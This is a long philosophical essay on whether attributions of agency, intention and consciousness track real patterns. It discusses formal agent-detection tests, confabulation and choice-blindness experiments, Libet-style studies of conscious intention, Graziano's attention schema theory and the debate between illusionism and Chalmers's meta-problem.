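One objection is that taking a stance towards something is itself a mental act. If a driver has beliefs only because a bystander interprets her, the bystander needs a mind to interpret her with. His mind would depend on a second interpreter, whose mind would depend on a third, and so on. Either the series never ends, or somebody has a mind that doesn't depend on being interpreted.

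This objection works against the view, which Dennett attributes to Richard Rorty, that the pattern exists only in the eyes of its beholders, but it is much weaker against Dennett. In his account, a driver has beliefs if interpreting her that way *would* help predict what she does, whether or not anybody tries. The bars in the frame likewise exist whether or not anyone sees them. If someone rewrote the dots as a string of letters and digits, people would no longer notice any bars, but a shorter description would still exist.

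Dennett keeps some connection between patterns and observers, since he says that a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition. Recognition may not require a mind, though, because a program can find a shorter description of some data, and we can explain how without supposing that it has beliefs. Usefulness is harder to separate from minds than brevity is, because things are useful only to someone with purposes. A defender of real patterns therefore does better to rely on compression and prediction than on usefulness.

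Fictionalists face the objection that pretending people have beliefs seems to require having beliefs. They can reply that pretence is a public practice, and describe how people speak and act in it without mentioning what they think. Churchland's critics make a similar objection to eliminativism. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker spoke of "cognitive suicide", because anyone who asserts that there are no beliefs apparently has to believe it. Churchland had compared this argument to one from someone who thinks living things contain a vital spirit and tells doubters that, if they were right, they would be dead. Both arguments assume the theory in dispute. The reply is fair, but Churchland still needs an account of assertion that doesn't mention belief.

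### Agent or device?

Several researchers have tried to turn Dennett's idea into an exact test for agents. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of how something moves. A device follows a set of reactions, such as turning right at a wall. An agent heads for a goal, with occasional errors. If both explanations are equally likely to begin with, then

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)].

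They applied this to a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons, which were its possible goals. The device could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move. Each score in the table is the negative logarithm of the probability that an explanation assigns to the path, so a lower score means a better fit.

| What the triangle does | Score as a device | Score as an agent |
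|---|---|---|
| Goes in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The agent explanation makes the straight path about 900 times as probable as the device explanation does. Orseau and colleagues place a thermostat "on the knife edge", because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room at this temperature" are about equally simple. A network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a clearer case for the agent explanation. The network only reacts to the current position, but "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its internal settings.

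Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this test depends only on what a thing actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might seem to be trying to stop the water. They propose that an agent is something that would act differently if its actions had different effects, provided it could learn of the change.

Their example is a mouse on ice with a square on either side. The mouse reaches the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 chance of getting the cheese, and going left gives it a 0.30 chance. If someone puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten instead, the two chances swap, and a mouse that learns this will start going left. The rock, by contrast, would not change if the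 pipe were wider.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. Designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. By the broader definition used so far, the thermostat alone is a simple agent, because it compensates for heat lost through an open window. The two definitions differ in which changes an agent must be able to cope with, not in how they describe what the thermostat does.

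The causal test also depends on how the researcher builds the causal model. Kenton and colleagues include extra variables for the rules that link one event to another, such as how slippery the ice is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that the same situation can be described without these variables, and that the test then finds no agent. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead asks whether a system's physical workings are consistent with its having rational beliefs and a goal. Consistency alone may be too easy to achieve, since McGregor and colleagues proved that every system is consistent with some such attribution.

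Abel and colleagues think such choices are unavoidable. Before asking whether a person with a stick is an agent, for example, one has to decide whether the stick is part of the agent. They suggest that one might choose between frames by how well each predicts or explains, but leave open how to do so.

### What still depends on the observer

In *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, Hallgren (2026) describes how scientists make these choices. Slime mould, a single-celled organism without a brain, can find the shortest route through a maze to food, and the next shortest if that one is blocked. According to Hallgren, a control theorist would treat the mould as a set of feedback loops, a developmental biologist as many cooperating parts with goals, and a computer scientist as a physical process that happens to carry out a search. A cognitive scientist would probably deny that it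 is an agent at all, because it has no memory system or inner representation of its goal.

Hallgren concludes that attributing agency is a way to compress behaviour for a particular purpose, not the discovery of a property of the mould itself. The first claim is well supported, but the second doesn't follow from it. The four approaches make different predictions, for instance about whether the mould will cope with an obstacle it has never met, and the mould's behaviour doesn't depend on who is watching. The observer chooses which behaviours to predict, where to draw the mould's boundary, and how much error to accept for a simpler account. Observers who make the same choices should agree on whether treating the mould as an agent gives better predictions.

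Some frames are also better than others by a standard that both sides can accept. In one of Orseau and colleagues' tests, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then changed course for another. Modelling it as an agent with a single fixed goal gave a score of 92.1, worse than the 64.5 for a device (lower is better). Allowing the agent to change its goal improved the score to 30.3. An observer who considered only fixed goals would have called the triangle a device and missed a pattern in its path.

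## Knowing one's own intentions and the feeling of acting

People seem to know their own goals without watching themselves, whereas an observer has to watch a triangle to judge whether it is heading for a balloon. A driver, for example, doesn't have to see her foot move to know that she wants to stop. If people do know their intentions directly, they have evidence for them that doesn't depend on predicting behaviour. But they may instead interpret themselves the way they interpret others, in which case they can be wrong about themselves in the same ways.

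### One method or two?

Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, argues that people use a single mental faculty to work out everybody's beliefs, desires and decisions, including their own. This faculty receives only sensory information, which in a person's own case includes mental images and inner speech that nobody else can observe. A woman who silently says "I'll ring Ruth tonight" has to interpret the sentence as a decision, just as she would if a friend said it aloud. Carruthers suggests that she doesn't notice doing so because the faculty relies on a rule that anyone who thinks she is in a mental state is in it, which leaves her no room for doubt about her own.

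Some of Carruthers's evidence comes from experiments in which students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favour of them. Students who think they chose freely report much weaker opposition afterwards, but those who think they had little choice do not. The arguments are usually equally good in both conditions, so the students probably haven't persuaded themselves. Carruthers thinks that those who believe they chose freely feel bad about the essay and give whichever answer makes it seem less harmful. If the experimenters first ask how important the issue is, these students play down its importance and go on opposing higher fees. A student who knew her real opinion directly would know that she was lying when she reported weaker opposition, which should make her feel worse.

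The rival view is that people can also introspect, or know their own thoughts in a way that nobody else can. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, compares four accounts of self-knowledge, three of which allow people to introspect beliefs and desires. Defenders of introspection such as Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich and Alvin Goldman accept that people sometimes interpret themselves, but think they don't always need to. Carruthers replies that nobody has explained when people use each method. The students were answering a simple question about their own opinion, which is when introspection ought to work.

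A philosopher commenting on his essay asks how a woman could know that her inner speech matches her beliefs if she has never had any other access to them. One possible answer is that an ability can be reliable even if nobody has checked it, as when a small child recognises anger in a parent's voice. The commenter also points out that the experiments show people make mistakes about their own thoughts, but don't show that they make as many as they do about other people's.

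### Reasons given after a choice

Nisbett and Wilson report the best-known evidence of such mistakes in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

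Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions by considering what would plausibly lead someone to prefer a pair of stockings, such as the knit or the weave. In several of their experiments, people who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as those who had been in it. This suggests that the participants weren't using private knowledge.

The shoppers were wrong about why one pair seemed better than another, but not about which pair they meant to choose, and they may also have been right about how they decided. A shopper might correctly remember choosing the pair that felt smoothest, without knowing that its position had made it feel smoother. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that the experiment tested whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can introspect the process of deciding.

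In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" before naming a detergent. Across eight such tasks, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. When explaining their answers, students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs, and said instead that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box. But if the word pairs only added to the expected answers, about half of the students who gave those answers would have done so anyway, so some of the explanations that sound mistaken may be true.

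Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to detect when people give false reasons for their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 trials (13 per cent), and in at most 26 per cent when later reports of noticing were included. Independent raters found the reasons for switched choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some of the reasons referred to features that only the rejected face had.

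Psychologists call this failure to notice "choice blindness", and they call giving an invented reason in good faith "confabulation". Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea. People noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jam changed from cinnamon-apple to bitter grapefruit.

These experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons for a choice they never made, but not that they had no reason for the choice they did make. Some participants gave reasons that could only have come from their original choice, such as saying they preferred a woman for her smile when the picture in their hand showed a solemn one. Every participant had also pointed to a face before the switch, so they had an intention, even if they soon forgot it. Johansson and colleagues accept that people can form detailed intentions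 in advance. The similarity between the reasons given for switched and unswitched choices doesn't prove that both were invented, because invented reasons can resemble real ones.

Confabulation is most striking in patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to one such patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. When asked to pick matching pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left, which the right hemisphere controls. His left hemisphere, which produced most of his speech, had not seen the snow, and he said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

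The patient gave this explanation without any access to what had prompted the choice. But a shovel is a sensible match for snow, so his right hemisphere had apparently chosen it for a purpose, though not the one he gave. The surgery had cut the connection through which he might have learned the real reason, so the case is weak evidence about people with intact brains.

### Do people know more than an observer would?

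If people only apply general theories to themselves, a well-informed observer should explain their choices as well as they do. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five studies with 1,144 people in total. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices.

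The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of someone's choices and could earn money for accuracy did worse, averaging about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and their average guess was only 0.44.

This is good evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain their choices no better than observers do. It doesn't refute Carruthers, whose theory allows people to use information that no observer has, such as the memory of silently saying "that kitchen is tiny." It also doesn't conflict with the stocking experiment, because Morris and colleagues told people to pay attention to how they chose, then asked about attributes they had in front of them. People may know which considerations they weighed and still miss an influence they never thought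 of as a consideration.

### How an act comes to feel willed

The psychologist Daniel Wegner applied a similar idea to the feeling of acting. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), he and Wheatley propose that people infer that they willed an act when a thought occurs shortly before the act (priority), matches it (consistency) and has no obvious rival as its cause (exclusivity). They imagine someone in a park on a windless day who thinks that a branch is about to move and sees it move at that moment. If this kept happening, she would begin to feel that she was moving the branch. They think the feeling of moving one's own arms and legs arises in the same way.

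Their experiment tested priority. Each of 51 students sat opposite an actor posing as another student. Both put their fingers on a board fixed to a computer mouse and moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 toys. Every 30 seconds or so they stopped, and the student rated how far she had intended the stop. Through headphones, the student heard words such as "swan", while the actor sometimes heard instructions to stop on the swan. On average, students rated these forced stops as 52 per cent intended. Ratings were higher when the student heard the word one or five seconds before the stop than when she heard it 30 seconds before or one second after. When the actor left the stops to the students, the students didn't stop closer to the toys they heard named, so they probably hadn't helped with the forced stops.

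The evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. The actor often failed to force a stop, so each interval had usable ratings from only 27 to 40 students, and only eight students had ratings for all four. Students also gave an average rating of only 56 per cent to the stops they really were free to make. That average and the one for forced stops are both near the middle of a scale from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop". The students may have been unsure who had stopped the board, rather than convinced that they had. Their own hands were on it too, so a middling rating might also accurately describe something two people did together.

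People can also make the opposite mistake. Wegner and Valerie Fuller asked students to press "yes" or "no" keys on behalf of a partner by sensing tiny movements in her fingers. The partner was an actor who couldn't hear the questions. The students answered 87 per cent of the easy questions correctly, which they could do only by using their own knowledge, but they attributed 37 per cent of the influence on the answers to her.

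### Libet's clock

Wegner and Wheatley also relied on experiments from the 1980s by the physiologist Benjamin Libet. His participants moved a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a spot go round a clock face, then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of brain activity before voluntary movements. It began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but participants placed the urge only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain may start a voluntary act before the person is aware of intending it.

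*Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* (2026) still draws a stronger conclusion, that the brains of Libet's participants were already "announcing the inevitability of a particular action". Averages taken only before movements can't show this, because they leave out every occasion when the same activity began and no movement followed. *Free will beyond confusion* (2026) adds that Libet himself didn't rule out free will and thought a person might not carry out a movement her brain had begun. *The performance of mind* (2026) objects that his participants had consciously decided to move when they agreed to the task, before the readiness potential began, and that only their awareness of the exact moment came late.

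In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues questioned whether the start of the readiness potential marks the start of anything. In their model, a person moves when the level of activity x in part of her brain crosses a threshold. In each short interval Δt, the level changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + noise

Here I is the steady push towards moving that comes from having agreed to the task, and k is the rate at which activity leaks away. Without noise, x would settle at I/k, a little below the threshold, and she would never move. Random fluctuations eventually push x over the threshold.

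The readiness potential, the gradual rise in brain activity recorded before voluntary movements, could be a product of averaging, in which case the start of the rise wouldn't make a movement inevitable. Suppose that waves occasionally splash over a sea wall, and someone averages film clips of the few seconds before each splash. The average shows the water rising smoothly, but the water also rose many times without reaching the top. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* reports that, on this account, the decision to move comes about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they become aware of it.

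Later experiments have tried to avoid the clock, since acting may distort people's memory of when they felt the urge. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) asked people to press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. If they heard a tone first, they had to hold still and say whether they had been preparing to move. Among the 20 people whose brain recordings the researchers analysed, activity before the tone did not differ between "yes" and "no" answers. It built up only before tones that came too late for people to stop. When the researchers counted those trials as "yes" answers, they found a build-up like the one in an earlier experiment that had linked the readiness potential to awareness.

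Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, found such a link using a more natural task. Their 51 participants typed as many words as they could from a category such as animals. Between words, a tone sometimes interrupted them, and they said whether they had been about to type the next word. Their answers suggested that they were aware of an intention more than a second before they would have started typing. Brain activity resembling the readiness potential was also stronger before tones that interrupted an intention.

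The two experiments may disagree because an intention to type "giraffe" has more content than an intention to press a key at no particular time. The one-second figure also can't be compared directly with Libet's 200 milliseconds, because asking people about an intention may make them notice it earlier. But the figure weakens the claim that people always become aware of their intentions at the last moment.

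As an alternative to Schurger's model, Gavenas and colleagues note that a steady rise in neural activity, at a speed that varies from trial to trial, could produce a readiness potential of the same shape. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* (2022) reports that cortical activity predicted lever pulls three to five seconds in advance, which suggests that the earlier activity isn't purely random. But predicting an act from earlier brain activity doesn't show that the act was already settled, or that a later intention made no difference.

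### Feeling agency and having it

The feeling of acting can be wrong, and two examples that Wegner and Wheatley describe are better evidence of this than the experiment with the toys. In one study, magnetic pulses to the brain influenced which index finger people moved, though they still felt that they were choosing. In the other example, a patient's left hand grabbed at objects and plucked at her clothes while she felt that it was acting by itself.

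The feeling of having willed an act can be wrong. Wegner's theory also gives a good reason to think the feeling doesn't cause the act, because it depends on a match between a thought and the act, which people can't check until they perceive the act. But the feeling is different from the intention to act, so we can't infer from either point whether the intention causes the act.

Wegner and Wheatley go further and call it an error to believe that conscious thoughts cause actions, arguing that unconscious processes could produce both. That is possible, but the experiment with the toys can't establish it, because the students didn't make the forced stops at all. To test it, one would have to change someone's conscious intention without changing its unconscious causes, and see whether she acted differently. Wegner and Wheatley accept that the feeling of will can be a sign that the mind is causing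 an action, and that the feeling and the causation probably coincide some of the time.

None of this shows that there are no agents. The students were mistaken about which agent had caused the forced stops, because the actor was steering towards the swan. A thermostat pursues a goal without feeling anything, and a person's intention could be a robust cause of what she does even if she were unaware of it. When Carruthers says that there is no conscious agency, he means that people make decisions unconsciously.

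Most people would say that a driver who brakes for a child before she is aware of deciding to brake has still braked, and would give her credit for missing the child. This counts against the objection that a person is only her conscious mind, which implies that whatever her unconscious processes do, including the braking, is not her doing.

Whether the feeling of acting is an illusion also depends on what acting feels like, which Horgan examines in *Causal Compatibilism about Agentive Phenomenology*. When someone makes a fist, she experiences *herself* as moving her fingers, rather than feeling a wish and then watching it move them. If that means experiencing herself as a cause outside the ordinary chain of physical events, the experience is an illusion for anyone who thinks all movements have physical causes. Horgan argues that the experience doesn't require anything so unusual, and that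 people very probably are the kind of agents they seem to be. If he is wrong, people lack a special power they seem to have, but they still pursue goals and find ways round obstacles.

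## Whether consciousness could be a model

A person could pursue goals and find ways round obstacles without feeling anything, so an account of why people attribute agency may not explain why they attribute experience. Experience here means phenomenal consciousness, which is how things feel to the one who has the experience, such as the hurt of a stubbed toe or the look of a red apple. According to the stopping-point hypothesis, people attribute minds because a mind is a useful place to end a causal explanation. That may explain why people attribute intentions, but it may not explain why they attribute pain, since causal explanations rarely end there.

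### Does anyone stop at a pain?

When a dog limps, its owner may decide that its paw hurts and then look for a thorn. The pain explains the limp, but the owner still wants to know what caused the pain. Pain also doesn't make an intention a better place to stop explaining, since Ruth's chance of crossing the river didn't depend on her feeling anything.

Attributing pain seems to have more to do with moral concern. In the mind survey, people's reluctance to harm a character correlated with how much Experience they thought it had, while the punishment they thought it deserved correlated with Agency. Gray and colleagues relate this to Aristotle's distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, who can have right or wrong done to them. But liking a character, wanting to save it from destruction and thinking it has a soul correlated with both Experience and Agency.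 We also can't tell from correlations across 13 characters what the attribution is for. People may be reluctant to hurt a baby because they think it feels pain, or they may be readier to think it feels pain because they don't want to hurt it.

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, argue that the survey shows how people compare characters, not how they divide up the mind. Each respondent had compared all the characters on a single capacity, such as joy, so nobody had to consider how joy relates to pain. Weisman's team instead asked each person to rate one character on 40 capacities. In their first study, 405 people rated either a beetle or a robot, chosen because people disagree about what these can do. In the fourth, 431 people each rated one of 21 things, ranging from a stapler to an adult human.

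All four studies produced the same three groups of capacities, which Weisman and colleagues call body, heart and mind. The table shows how closely ratings of six capacities followed each group in the first study. A number near 1 means a close match.

| Capacity | Body | Heart | Mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiencing pain | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Being conscious | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Having intentions | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
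| Holding beliefs | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| Seeing things | 0.35 | −0.08 | 0.63 |
| Working toward a goal | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

Pain and working toward a goal belong to different groups, so an explanation of why people attribute one need not cover the other. Seeing belongs in the same group as working toward a goal, and people were quite willing to say that a robot can see. Belief is grouped oddly, which Weisman and colleagues suspect is because the phrase "holding beliefs" made people think of moral convictions.

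Intentions fit this picture less well, because people attributed them together with pain and hunger more than with goals. Weisman and colleagues suggest that people associate bodily needs with animals moving on their own. A hungry animal goes looking for food, so attributing hunger to it helps predict what it will do. Attributing experiences therefore has uses besides moral concern, at least among the American adults in these studies. When Weisman and colleagues repeated the original survey with 248 people, they found its two dimensions again, so the number of dimensions depends on which comparison people are asked to make.

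### From attention to a claim of awareness

The people in these studies were judging other beings. They are surer of their own experiences, and they don't seem to infer them in order to explain anything. A man looking at an apple doesn't conclude that he is conscious of it to make sense of his behaviour.

In his attention schema theory, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes another reason why a brain might represent itself as having experiences. The theory starts from attention, which Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, describe as a competition between signals for the brain's limited resources. When Bob attends to an apple, the signals that represent it become stronger and have more effect on the rest of his brain. The outcome of the competition depends partly on his surroundings, since a flash or a bang will win it, and partly on control by the brain itself.

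Control works better with a model of the thing controlled. Suppose someone is steering a searchlight from inside a hut on a dark night. If he can see only what the beam lights up, then when he sees nothing he can't tell whether it is pointing at an empty field or at the sky. A dial showing the beam's direction would help him a great deal, even if it showed nothing about the motor or the wiring. Graziano proposes that the brain similarly keeps a running model of its own attention, called the attention schema, which leaves out neurons and the competition between signals. When a person attends to an apple, the schema depicts something much simpler, a mind that has taken vivid possession of the apple.

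Information from the model then reaches the parts of the brain responsible for thought and speech. Bob's visual system supplies the information that there is a red apple, and his attention schema supplies the information that he is experiencing it, so he reports both. *Illusionism Big and Small* (Graziano, 2024) compares this schema to the brain's model of the arm. With his eyes shut, Bob can say that his arm is in the air, though he can't feel how many bones it has. If he lost the arm, he might still feel it as a phantom limb. Someone might conclude from this that Bob has a ghostly arm that only he can detect. Graziano thinks that people who look for a non-physical essence of consciousness make the same mistake.

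He proposes that the brain models attention, for three reasons. Attention is a physical process that can affect neurons, so the brain could detect it. It resembles what people describe when they say they are conscious of something. It also changes when their reports change. For example, a driver who says she was not conscious of a road sign almost certainly paid it no attention.

Missing detail can't fully explain why consciousness seems non-physical, however. The brain's model of the arm leaves out bones and blood vessels, yet nobody thinks their arm is non-physical. *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a review that covers a later version of the theory, traces the seemingly special character of experience to how sparse the model is, so its explanation has the same problem. One possible answer is that people can correct their impression of their arms by looking at them, but they can't look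 at their own attention. The philosopher Derk Pereboom similarly argues that nobody can check introspection from another angle or with a measuring instrument.

The theory also applies to how people understand one another. Graziano and Sabine Kastner connected awareness with the brain's social abilities when they first proposed the theory in 2011. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross wants to know if a driver is aware of him, and treating her as aware is a simple way to track her attention. If people use the same kind of model for themselves and others, then attributing awareness is useful for prediction, whether or not attributing pain is. This doesn't show that an explanation should stop at awareness.

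### Testing the attention schema

*Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) summarises some experimental support for the claim that a model of attention helps to control attention. In 2016, Webb, Kean and Graziano found that disrupting people's model of their attention affected their ability to direct it voluntarily. But experimenters can't observe the supposed model in a person, so they have to infer that they have disrupted it.

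Artificial agents avoid this difficulty because researchers can add a model or leave it out. In 2021, Wilterson and Graziano trained an agent to follow a ball through a noisy display and catch it with a paddle. They compared agents with and without an attention schema and found that agents needed the schema to learn to control their attention. The 2024 work examined when a schema would emerge through training, which partly answers the objection that Wilterson and Graziano had built theirs in. A schema emerged when controlling attention required one, and it contained some information about the current state of the agent's attention.

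*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes an experiment that can test whether an attention schema makes a network's attention easier for other networks to read. One group of networks, some with a schema and some without, learned to categorise images. Other networks then had to distinguish genuine records of the first group's attention from scrambled ones.

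None of these tasks gives an agent any reason to describe itself as having experiences, so they can't show that people describe themselves that way because of the model. A better test would use a system that had learned nothing about consciousness from people. If it began to describe itself as aware only when it had a schema and could report what the schema contained, that would strongly support the theory's last step.

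The theory also has to explain laboratory cases in which people attend to something without being aware of it. Graziano and Webb count its ability to do so as an advantage, because a model can always diverge from what it represents. But if the theory says that awareness usually follows attention and also allows exceptions, neither observation tests it very severely. The prediction about control is a better test, since it implies that people should have more difficulty directing their attention when they are unaware of what they are attending to.

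### Is the felt quality an illusion?

If the theory is right about why Bob says he has an experience of the apple, he might still have an experience that his brain describes badly, or he might have nothing of the kind he describes. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) compares this choice to the one facing someone who sees an apparent case of psychokinesis, the supposed power to move things by thought. That person could accept it and revise physics, accept it and explain it by a known force such as magnetism, or look for the trick. The table applies these options to a toothache.

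| View | The felt quality of a toothache | What remains to be explained |
|---|---|---|
| Radical realism | Real, and beyond present science | How it fits into the physical world |
| Conservative realism | Real and physical | Why some brain activity feels like anything |
| Illusionism | Illusory | Why it seems real |

Illusionists accept that people have toothaches and hate them. According to Closer To Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, a summary that Frankish has approved, he does not deny that conscious experiences are real, only that they have phenomenal properties, the simple inner feels that seem to make a toothache hurt or an apple look red. He thinks that when people introspect, they detect complicated physical features of what their senses are doing, which he calls "quasi-phenomenal", and misrepresent them together as one simple feel.

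Dennett compares people's knowledge of their own minds to a computer's desktop, much as Hoffman does with their perception of tables and trees. But Dennett warns that there is no inner user watching a screen, only separate unconscious processes with limited access to one another. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey compares consciousness to an ungainly object that looks like an impossible solid triangle from exactly the right angle. Someone who knows how the object is built still sees the triangle, which may be why believing in illusionism doesn't make a toothache seem any different.

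Dennett also argues that people don't know their own phenomenal properties as well as they think. *Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers* (Loginov, 2024) discusses an example in which someone stops enjoying her usual morning coffee. The coffee may taste the same to her and she no longer likes that taste, or it may taste different and she would still enjoy the old taste. Dennett thinks she can't tell which has happened by introspection. This is good evidence that people can be wrong about how an experience compares with an earlier one, much as they can sincerely give invented reasons for a choice, but it is weaker evidence that the coffee has no felt taste this morning.

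Graziano calls his own theory illusionist but rejects what he calls hard illusionism, the view that the brain's model of experience represents nothing. He argues that evolution shapes brains to model things worth tracking, so it seems unlikely to have produced an elaborate model of nothing in nearly every human being. He compares Bob's account of consciousness to a picture of a real house that has become blurred from too much photocopying. He therefore prefers the word "caricature".

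This objection doesn't apply to Frankish, who also thinks that introspection tracks something real and misdescribes it. The two agree about most of what goes on in Bob's head, but disagree about whether the thing tracked should be called phenomenal consciousness. Frankish defends strong illusionism, the view that there are no felt qualities. He distinguishes it from weak illusionism, the view that felt qualities exist but lack some of the features they seem to have, such as being private or impossible to describe.

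### Why people say that they are conscious

The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why brain processes are accompanied by experience at all. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) sets out a second problem, which is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. Saying things like "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" is a behaviour, so neuroscientists should in principle be able to explain it like any other, by finding the mechanism that produces it. The attention schema is one candidate for that mechanism.

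It might be possible to fully explain what people say about consciousness without mentioning consciousness. Chalmers states a debunking argument based on this possibility, though he rejects its conclusion.

1. People's beliefs about their own consciousness have a correct explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If so, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So people's beliefs about their own consciousness are not justified.

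The argument resembles the one against the villagers' belief in an angry storm spirit, which would have arisen with or without a spirit.

A neuroscientist could explain why a woman believes there is a table in front of her by describing signals in her brain, without mentioning the table. The same signals could also occur without a table, if someone stimulated her brain in the right way. Neither fact gives her a reason to doubt that the table is there, because in her case the table caused the signals. An explanation is independent of tables in a sense that undermines her belief only if tables neither cause the belief nor constitute any of its causes.

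Solving the meta-problem would show that one can explain talk of consciousness without using the word "consciousness", but not that consciousness has no part in producing the talk. If a toothache is a process in the brain, then a description of that process is a description of the toothache, and the process causes the sufferer to say that it hurts. So the argument fails against anyone who thinks that experience is physical and has effects. It has much more force against someone who thinks that experience is something non-physical with no effects on the brain, because on that view people would complain of toothache in the same words even if they felt nothing.

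Graziano makes the same point from neuroscience. Most theories of consciousness try to explain how neurons produce a feeling, but he thinks they also need to explain how the feeling affects neurons so that people can talk about it. Blood flows through Bob's brain, but he can't report the pattern of flow because his brain has no accessible representation of it. So "he says he has experiences because he has them" is an incomplete explanation. A physicalist can complete it by describing how one brain process comes to represent another. If the feeling is the process being represented, no special detector of feelings is needed.

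A model's usefulness supports only some of what people believe about experience. Suppose the dial in the searchlight hut has a small flame painted on its pointer. The operator's success in aiming the beam is good evidence that the dial tracks the beam's direction. It is no evidence that the lamp burns oil, because the dial would work as well without the flame. Similarly, an attention schema helps only if it follows attention closely. It would help just as much if attention had no felt quality, so its usefulness gives people no reason to believe that attention has one.

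Chalmers thinks that people are directly acquainted with their experiences, so they don't need a causal link to be justified in believing in them. Joseph Levine also favours acquaintance, but admits in *On the Meta-Problem* (2019) that it is unclear how acquaintance with what we experience could provide data for a theory of consciousness.

A second argument applies even if people are acquainted with their own consciousness. If brain processes that don't require consciousness make people say they are conscious, then those who are right seem to be right by luck. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Chalmers quotes, objects that on such a view Chalmers's fingers type papers about consciousness for reasons that have nothing to do with it, and the papers just happen to be correct. Chalmers concedes that this is uncomfortable. He thinks the most promising reply is that consciousness itself plays the causal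 role in producing the reports, and that the remaining work is to show how.

*The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness* (Frankish, 2019) challenges readers to say what could justify continued confidence in consciousness once someone has explained away every intuition about it. *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* (White, 2020) doubts that explaining people's reports of experience will bring anyone closer to explaining experience itself. They could both be right, because if there is something more than the reports, studying the reports may never reveal it.

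### Would an illusion of pain hurt?

The most common objection to illusionism is that an experience cannot differ from how it seems. When a straight stick looks bent in water, its appearance differs from reality. John Searle argued that this cannot happen with consciousness, because there the appearance is the reality. If it seems to a patient that her tooth hurts, then it hurts, and calling the pain an illusion does not make it any less bad. Galen Strawson, who also rejects illusionism, describes the denial of conscious experience as "the most remarkable episode in the whole history of ideas".

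Dennett complains that people who raise this objection assume he holds a view that refutes itself. Illusionists reply that "seems" has two meanings. A thing can seem a certain way by producing a feeling, or by leading someone to judge or represent it that way. Frankish accepts that explaining an illusory feeling by a real feeling during introspection would defeat the purpose. So he holds that the introspective representation has no felt quality either, and that it makes the patient judge that she is in pain, with all the conviction and distress that go with that judgement.

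Although Chalmers is a realist, he agrees that this is coherent. Experiments suggest that people don't see their surroundings in detail up to the edges of their vision, although most think they do. Their mistake is a false judgement about their own experience, and they can make it without having an additional, detailed experience. Strong illusionists explain all apparent experiences this way.

The example shows that people can be wrong about how much they experience. It helps less with pain, because everyone in the example still sees something. Chalmers argues that strong illusionism is false because people sometimes feel pain, and nobody would if strong illusionism were true. He models the argument on G. E. Moore's attempt to prove that there is an external world by holding up his hands.

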